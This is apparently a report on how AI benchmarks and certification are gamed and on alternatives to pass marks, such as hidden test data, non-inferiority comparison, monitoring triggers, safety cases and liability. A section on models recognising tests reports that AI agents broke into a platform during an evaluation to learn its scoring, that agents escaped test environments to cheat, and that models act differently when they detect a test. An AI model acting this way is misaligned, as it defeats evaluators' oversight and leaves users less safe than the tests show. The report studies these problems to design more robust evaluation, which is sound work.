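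The researchers also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in how much voters liked the answers. If so, choosing the higher-scoring version would give the company a model better suited to the ranking, but not necessarily better at other work.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, disputes much of this. It replied that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so they were consistent with each other. It said that a policy published in March 2024 lets any company test as many versions as the site has room for. By its own calculation, choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and this advantage disappears as new votes come in. Arena also promised that when a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will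 mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 fresh votes.

Arena's criticism of the study's simulation is fair. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and the size of the gain depends on how much variation they assumed. Several of them also worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the ranking, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the software developer Willison objected that Arena's first public response skipped the main problem, that companies could quietly withdraw their other scores.

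New votes correct for luck on a ranking that never closes, but a certification test usually ends on a particular day, and no new data arrive to lower a lucky score. A maker who tests many versions and submits the best result therefore gets the full increase in the chance of passing that comes from repeated attempts.

### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that did well on Chatbot Arena differed from the one people could download. Meta had customised the Arena version for conversation, and it gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

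Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could judge for themselves. It said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena then added the downloadable version of Maverick, which came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

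Meta had labelled the customised model "experimental", and the ranking's rules did not specifically forbid such versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. The entry was therefore closer to lawful optimisation than to fraud, though readers couldn't tell from the label that the score belonged to a different model from the one on offer. Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports.

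A company can test its ordinary model under special conditions. Reiter (2025) describes a rerun of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software. An outside researcher, Alejandro Cuadron, got much lower scores for OpenAI's o1 model than OpenAI had reported. Reiter attributes the gap to changes OpenAI had made to the test set-up. He thinks the changes could perhaps be justified but made comparison with other companies' models meaningless.

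### Training on the test

Companies whose models appear on Chatbot Arena also receive visitors' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. To measure the benefit, they trained versions of one model on the same amount of material but varied how much came from the site. The version trained without any data from the site won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar questions, while the version that got 70% of its training material from the site won 49.9%. Gains on other kinds of task were limited.

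Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence of how real visitors would vote. The experiment is still relevant to certification, because fixed question sets and automated judges are common there. Practice on questions of the same type was enough to double the model's score, even though it had not memorised the answers to the 500 questions. China's test-preparation agencies offer roughly this kind of practice. New questions of the same type wouldn't expose it, so a tester would also need to try the different tasks that customers care about.

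### Fairness gains that don't last

American law encourages companies to search for less discriminatory alternatives, which gives them a reason to compare many models. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn in *D-Hacking* that such a search can find a model that looks fair only on the data at hand. The name comes from "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

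They trained four common types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to reduce the gap between approval rates for men and women. They repeated this ten times, each time randomly splitting the data into training and test sets. The table compares the average gap with the gap on the split where the worst model, logistic regression, did best.

| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the selected division |
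|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

On average, logistic regression's gap was about twice as large as the other three models', but a company that published only the selected division could present it as the fairest of the four. Its accuracy was about 92% either way, so the accuracy figure would not have revealed the larger gap.

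A company can make this mistake without being dishonest. A team that splits its data only once, as many do, may happen to get the lucky split and never learn that nine others would have given a worse result.

The gap can also widen when a model is used on new people. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained and tested models on one part of Boston and then applied them to another. The gap grew from 8.7% to 30.6% for logistic regression, but only from 1.1% to 2.7% for the support vector machine. These demonstrations on public datasets show that a good fairness figure from one dataset is poor evidence about a product's future applicants, but they don't show how often companies get such results in practice.

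Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. Simson, in a thesis on fairness in machine learning, proposes running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting the whole range of results. If a program looks fair in three of 200 combinations, readers can then see that the favourable result is unusual.

### Models that recognise tests

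Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the emissions test, but a general-purpose AI model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, because its training material includes many exam questions and published benchmarks. Developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have reported that the reasoning their models write before an answer sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test.

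If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test won't show how it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot answers safely 95% of the time when it recognises a question as part of a test, and 80% of the time otherwise. If it recognises four-fifths of the test questions, it will score 92% and meet a 90% pass mark. Its users, whose questions don't look like a test, will get safe answers 80% of the time. A tester could look for such a gap by mixing test questions into records of real conversations, provided the model can't tell them apart.

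Some models have gone further and interfered with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on computers) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

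That finding is somewhat uncertain because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records. One of those agents had taken part in the attack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The investigators don't believe the agent misled them, but they had no way to confirm this.

There have been other incidents like this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers. Keeping the answers secret protects a test from a developer who might train on them, but it offers less protection against an agent that can look for weaknesses in the scoring during the test. Cotra told Axios that relying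 only on better security for test environments is a "losing battle" because the agents will keep becoming more capable.

These problems apply much more to agents and chatbots than to simple classifiers. A program that only compares two faces and returns a score cannot explore the tester's computer, although its maker could still program it to recognise the test images.

### Why there is little proof of gaming in certification

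Researchers have plenty of evidence of gaming on AI rankings, partly because outsiders can obtain the models and repeat the tests cheaply. Documented cases in formal AI certification are scarce, possibly because gaming is rarer there. Independent laboratories run some of the tests, and a company risks far more by lying to a regulator than by gaming a website's ranking. Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in the penalties described above, while Arena publicly rebuked Meta and changed its policy.

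Hardly anyone checks for gaming. Few AI products are independently retested after approval, and FIDO's laboratories can't publish their reports. Volkswagen's cars passed official tests for years before an outside group paid for road tests. In English hospitals, Bevan and Hood found that evidence of gaming emerged mostly by chance, from particular inquiries and anecdotes.

Failing a retest doesn't prove that a product's maker gamed the original test. Some glucose meters and antigen tests have fallen short in independent studies. Their makers may have chosen favourable samples for the original studies, but poor manufacturing or weaknesses in those studies could also explain the results. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator would need the maker's records of every test it ran, including the ones it didn't submit.

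Fraud is probably the least common way for a weak AI product to get a certificate. It requires people to lie and keep quiet, whereas choosing convenient data or the best of many results often breaks no rule. For example, a maker can test 30 versions of a product on its own images, submit the best version's results, and show an inspector a genuine test report.

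## What can replace or support a pass mark?

A pass mark is a rule about results. Governments can also make rules about methods or management. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out when each kind works best. For software that looks for tumours in X-rays, a rule about results might require it to find 90% of them. A rule about methods might require the maker to train it on images from at least five hospitals. A rule about management would require the maker to work out what could go wrong, plan how to prevent it and keep records of whether the plan works.

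According to Coglianese and Lazer, rules about results suit problems where the regulator can measure the results cheaply. Rules about methods suit industries where companies work in similar ways and the technology changes slowly, because one method can fit them all. The case for management rules is strongest when results are hard to measure and companies differ widely, because each company knows its own operations better than the government does.

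In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules, so regulators should mostly rely on management rules. But they accept performance tests for narrow, well-defined tasks. For example, regulators can give AI-assisted brakes the same test as any other brakes. This exception also seems to cover face matching and retinal screening, but not general-purpose chatbots.

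Coglianese also warns that a rule about one result can make other results worse. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, he describes American rules that required medicine containers to be hard for children to open. Adults struggled to open them too, and some left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. He also describes how regulators tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and the bags that passed endangered children and smaller adults. Regulators kept performance tests in both cases, but they added a requirement that adults could open the containers and developed a more sophisticated test for air bags.

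A better test doesn't help if a company can cheat on it. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2015) concludes that performance rules work only "when regulated firms' performance can be assured".

### Hidden test data

An independent body can keep its test data secret, test every product on it and regularly replace some of the examples. NIST keeps the face images for its evaluations private, and MLCommons does the same with its official chatbot prompts. Developers can't train on secret data, but they can still learn a little about it from each score they receive.

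*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates an attack on the kind of ranking used by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and an attacker submits 1,000 sets of random answers. All of them score close to 50%, but about half score slightly more by luck. The attacker keeps those sets and answers each question the way most of them did. The combined answers will score about 61% on this test, but still only 50% on new questions.

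Kaggle's contestants can see the questions but not the answers. Hiding the questions too wouldn't prevent the attack, because a contestant can write a program that always gives the same arbitrary answer to the same image. An honest developer can also get an inflated score by keeping every change that raises it, since some of those changes help only on the hidden questions.

The Ladder method limits what a developer learns from each attempt. The tester reports a new score only if it beats the developer's best reported score by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If the best reported score is 88% and the margin is one percentage point, a version that scores 88.6% and one that scores 70% are both reported as 88%. A version that scores 89.4% is reported as 89%, because the method also rounds the score. The developer can't accumulate small, lucky gains, and with this margin can see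 at most 100 improvements between 0% and 100%.

Blum and Hardt calculate how far the best reported score can be from the truth after k submissions on a test with n questions:

ordinary scoring, under attack: error grows at least in proportion to √(k / n)

Ladder: error is at most proportional to (log(k × n) / n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 questions, increasing the number of submissions from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by ten but raises the second by only about 13%.

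In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, ordinary scoring gave a badly inflated result, while the Ladder's was only slightly too high. When the researchers applied the method to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed, so honest contestants would lose little. Both experiments used a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between two entries. By the researchers' estimate, this is a loose test that an entry would pass by luck alone about 15% of the time.

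A developer can weaken the Ladder by submitting under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. A company with ten accounts would need a test ten times as large, so a certifier should check who owns each applicant. The certifier should also run the products on its own computers, because a developer can record any questions sent to its servers.

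Renewing the data takes work. Three people who each spend a minute labelling each of 4,000 images need 200 hours in total, and difficult medical images take longer. Testing can also be slow. The feasibility study for Ofcom estimated that its accreditation scheme would take 6 to 14 months to set up and that each accreditation could then take 4 to 9 months. A developer that updates its program every month would have replaced the tested version several times before the result came out.

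### Comparison on the same cases

A buyer can require a new product to do about as well as the current product or practice, rather than reach a fixed score. Coglianese and Crum suggest that regulators could demand such a comparison before a company deploys an AI tool, since the people the tool replaces make mistakes too.

Drug trials have a method for this, called *non-inferiority testing*. The testers set a margin in advance, which is how much worse the new product may be than the current one. The new product passes only if the test rules out a larger loss. Suppose radiologists find 80% of tumours unaided and 90% with their current software. A margin of ten percentage points would let in a replacement that gave them no help. A margin of four points would preserve at least six of the ten points that the current software adds.

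The hospital has its radiologists read the same 500 X-rays with tumours twice, once with each program and with a long enough gap to forget them:

| | Found with the new program | Missed with the new program |
|---|---|---|
| Found with the current program | 425 | 25 |
| Missed with the current program | 20 | 30 |

They find 450 tumours (90%) with the current program and 445 (89%) with the new one, a difference of −1 point. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 45 tumours found with only one program:

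standard error = √(25 + 20 − (25 − 20)² / 500) / 500 = 1.3 points

lower bound = −1 − (1.96 × 1.3) = −3.6 points

The test rules out a loss of more than 3.6 points, so the new program passes if the allowed loss is four points. With the same two detection rates on separate groups of 500 patients, the lower bound would be −4.8 points and the program would fail. Testing both programs on the same cases makes the comparison more precise because neither can have an easier set.

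"No significant difference" is a much weaker claim than non-inferiority. Suppose radiologists find 45 of 50 tumours with the current program and 40 with the new one. The new program does ten percentage points worse, but a gap that size can arise by chance in such a small sample, so its maker could truthfully report no significant difference. Under a non-inferiority rule, the maker would need a larger test.

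A maker can still game the comparison by choosing a weak product to compare with. Careless testing can also help a poor program pass, since mislabelled X-rays tend to make good and poor programs look more alike. The hospital also needs a separate margin for false alarms, or the new program could match the old one's detection rate by flagging far more healthy patients. If each new product only has to come close to the last, small losses can accumulate, as with American medical devices cleared by comparison with a predecessor. Comparing every product with the original as well would prevent this.

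The method doesn't require a nationally agreed test set, but the result applies only to cases like those in the comparison. It costs most when doctors currently do the task, because the hospital has to pay them to read hundreds of extra images.

### Acceptance tests on local data

Buyers can test a product on their own recent cases before anyone relies on it. A hospital might run the program for a few months without showing the results to doctors, then compare its answers with the confirmed diagnoses. This solves much of the problem of an unknown test distribution, because the cases come from the hospital's own patients.

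Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, an American non-profit that works on health care safety, advises hospitals to first ask whether a device solves a real problem for their staff and suits their working conditions. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he also tells them to ask whose data the maker used to develop and test it, and he wants suppliers to disclose this in something like a nutrition label. Buyers should also ask who else uses the product and whether those places are similar to their own. The answers can show a hospital which of its patients the existing evidence leaves out, so it can test the device most thoroughly on them.

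Many buyers have too few cases for a precise test. If a hospital takes 2,000 chest X-rays a month and 1% show a given disease, it sees 20 positive cases. A program that finds 18 of them has a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Collecting 300 positive cases would take 15 months. The hospital could use older X-rays, but these may not reflect recent changes. It could also share the work with other hospitals, but only if their patients and X-ray machines are similar.

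The supplier shouldn't see the test cases beforehand. If its engineers need local data to choose the decision threshold, the buyer can give them half the cases and keep the other half for the test. The buyer may be a bigger risk than the supplier, because managers who have already announced a new system have a reason to excuse a bad result. Writing the pass mark and the right to cancel into the contract makes this harder, provided nobody can quietly change the contract afterwards.

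### Monitoring with preset triggers

Even a good acceptance test shows only how a system performed during the period it covers. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) points out that many AI medical devices are evaluated with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave as patients, data and clinical practice change. The agency asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure performance in use, what prompts them to investigate further and how they respond to a decline.

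Suppose a program has an error rate of 5% when a hospital accepts it. Each month, staff check its answers on 200 randomly chosen cases and expect about 10 errors. The hospital decides in advance to investigate at 15 errors and to stop using the program at 18.

| | 15 errors or more | 18 errors or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in one month if the error rate is still 5% | 8% | 1.2% |
| Chance in one month if the error rate has doubled to 10% | About 90% | About 70% |

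A sound program would trigger an unnecessary investigation about once a year and have about a 14% chance of being suspended unnecessarily during the year. If the error rate doubled, the hospital would probably suspend the program within two months. A lower trigger would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms, the same trade-off as when setting a decision threshold.

As with the retinal software, the sample has to include cases the program cleared. Checking those properly can require extra scans or a second expert reading, and these checks make up much of the cost of monitoring.

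A preset trigger also needs someone with the power to act on it. Schabacker urges hospitals to decide who that is before they introduce a device. Health Data Management separates the decisions to override the device at once, suspend it across a unit and bring it back into use. Schabacker also doubts that requiring a clinician to look at each image offers much protection, because a hospital may not know how often a brief look catches a serious error. The hospital could find out by auditing a sample of the reviews.

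FDA has begun to build a wider monitoring system. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on interactive dashboards. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results will take some time. FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, and the project can probably follow only some of them closely. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI.

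The agency's rules are developing slowly. It published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives in January 2025, and Taylor reports that finalising it is a priority for fiscal year 2027. In August 2026 the agency issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which covers monitoring after approval (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. So far the agency has asked others what should trigger action but has not set a general trigger.

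FDA also lets makers agree future changes with it in advance, a power Congress wrote into law in December 2022. In a *predetermined change control plan*, a maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results the new version must reach. Once FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can introduce those changes without applying again, which lets it correct a decline in performance quickly. But if it tests every update on the same images, it will gradually fit the program to them, so the plan needs fresh data or a method like the Ladder.

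The maker and the regulator still have to agree which changes fall outside the plan. For a similar problem, Ofcom's feasibility study suggested tying accreditation to a particular version and reassessing after any significant update, but noted that somebody would have to define "significant". Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should distinguish what a maker can monitor continuously, what it should test periodically and which changes require a full reassessment, because repeating every test after every change would cost too much.

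Monitoring is easiest to game when the maker chooses the sample or decides what counts as an error. Whatever the trigger, some people are harmed before enough errors add up to set it off. Monitoring alone is therefore a poor fit for products where a single mistake could kill many people.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, applies this approach to driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. It lists hazards and other matters that the argument must cover and calls for an independent assessment, but doesn't set a maximum error rate or a number of test miles.

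Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle bus on one campus route in daylight. Its claim that the bus is safe there depends on smaller claims, for example that the bus detects pedestrians, brakes in time and stops running in heavy rain. Each claim needs evidence, and some need a pass mark, which the company can derive from the risk on its own route. If about 200 people a year step in front of the bus and the company wants fewer than one to go undetected every ten years, the miss rate must be below 1 in 2,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 independent trials without a miss.

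A safety case can also reveal a weak assumption that a test of the software would miss. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. As Coglianese and Crum recount, the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was, and the human meant to take over was distracted, allegedly by a television show on her phone. They suggest that an outside review of the company's plans might have led to more testing at night. A safety case would also have required the company to give evidence that the human would step in.

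Bisconti and Galisai recommend safety cases, which they call assurance cases, for AI under European law. Nobody can explain the internal workings of many AI systems well enough to prove the systems safe, so makers have to combine test results with arguments about what those results show. If nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing the system to a few users first and expanding only while monitoring finds no harm. They want makers to update the argument whenever the model is retrained or its working conditions change.

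The main objection is that people can treat a safety case as mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the fleet had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the document as a formality.

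The same could easily happen with AI, because the company that writes the argument wants to sell the product. An assessor who only checks that every claim has a document attached won't notice weak evidence. It would help to pay independent experts to look for flaws in the argument, and to publish the argument so that others can look too. But experts are expensive, and two assessors may still disagree about whether the argument is good enough. A regulator will also find it harder to defend a rejection in court than if the product had missed a numeric threshold.

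### Certified management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibility for them, check its own work and correct problems. An outside body can audit the organisation and certify that its management system meets the standard. The certificate doesn't cover the accuracy of any product, so a company could hold one and sell a face recogniser with a false match rate of 1 in 100, as long as it had set, measured and recorded its own targets as the standard requires.

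Management rules have worked in other industries. American meat inspectors used to rely on sight and smell, which often miss microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to identify the points in their process where they can control contamination, set a limit for each and record whether they stay within it. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after governments adopted such rules, and less toxic air pollution in American states that required companies to plan how to prevent it.

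However, the food rules include checks that an AI management certificate may lack. As Coglianese and Lazer explain, inspectors can take their own samples of the meat, and a company breaks the rules if it ships contaminated food, whatever its plan says. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals has much weaker checks. Companies must write plans for using less of the chemicals, but they don't have to carry out the plans, and the public can't see them.

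A company can game certification by keeping tidy records of a process that changes nothing, or by leaving its riskiest product outside the scope of the audit. Buyers should therefore check what a certificate covers and ask for error rates separately. Certification requires staff time and auditors' fees, but one management system can cover many products, including chatbots whose uses are too varied for a single accuracy test.

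### Liability and insurance

The law can let companies choose their own tests but hold them liable for the harm they cause. A company that expects to pay compensation has a reason to prevent errors that no regulator thought of, and nobody has to specify a test distribution in advance. Insurance can add a check before harm occurs, because an insurer may charge more for a poorly tested product or refuse to cover it. Coglianese and Lazer report that the US Environmental Protection Agency tried using insurers' safety engineers as auditors of chemical plants.

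Liability gives companies too weak an incentive if victims seldom win. Suppose better software would cost a company £300,000 and prevent £1 million of harm. If victims recover only a fifth of their losses on average, the better software would save the company only £200,000 in compensation, so leaving the software as it is would be cheaper. An applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects may never learn that a program was involved, let alone prove that it made a mistake. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone is sometimes inadequate for this kind of reason, particularly with problems such as pollution.

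Companies can also reduce what they owe by passing responsibility to customers in a contract or by selling a risky product through a subsidiary with little money. Compulsory insurance helps when the subsidiary can't pay, because victims can still collect from the insurer. But insurers need data on past claims to set a sensible price, and a new kind of AI product has none. They may then rely on a pass mark or certificate, with all the weaknesses of the underlying test.

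### Choosing and combining

The table gives rough ratings, which depend on how well somebody designs and runs each scheme.

| Option | Needs a fixed test distribution? | Cost | Resistance to gaming | Ease of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test data | Yes, with regular renewal | High for the tester | High if the tester limits feedback | High |
| Comparison on the same cases | No, but both products need the same cases | Medium, or high if people must repeat the work | Medium | High once the margin is fixed |
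| Local acceptance test | No, the buyer's cases define it | Medium for every buyer | High if the supplier can't see the cases | High with a firm contract |
| Monitoring with triggers | No | Medium, but it continues | Medium, or low if the maker picks the sample | High if someone must act on the trigger |
| Safety case | No | High | Low without critical reviewers | Low |
| Certified management system | No | Medium | Low | Medium for the process, low for results |
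| Liability and insurance | No | Low at first, high after harm | Medium | Low when harm is hard to prove |

A hidden test before a product enters use works well when combined with monitoring afterwards. The test keeps out products that are clearly too weak before they can hurt anyone, and monitoring catches those that do worse in practice than on the test or decline later. Hospitals can also report the errors they find to the body that holds the test, which can add similar cases to the next version. This brings the test closer to real use with each renewal, but the body should keep enough ordinary cases that the test doesn't cover only hard ones.

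A hospital can run a local acceptance test between the hidden test and routine monitoring. Because the hospital already knows that the product can do the task, the local test can concentrate on what is different about its own patients and equipment rather than repeat the whole hidden test. The result also gives the hospital a starting error rate for calculating its monitoring triggers. A small clinic that can't afford its own test could rely on a similar hospital's result and monitor more closely at first.

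Safety cases and management systems are more useful when someone other than the maker measures the results. A management system can make sure staff carry out the monthly checks, and a safety case can set out the reasons why 18 errors is the right point to stop. If a regulator accepts both without independent measurement, it has the maker's documents but still doesn't know the error rate.

Liability also works better alongside measurement, since monitoring records can help a victim prove what went wrong. But a company has a reason not to look for errors if the records can be used against it, so the law has to require the checks and penalise missing records. The law also shouldn't treat a passed test as a complete defence, because a maker that learned of a serious fault after approval would then have less reason to fix it.
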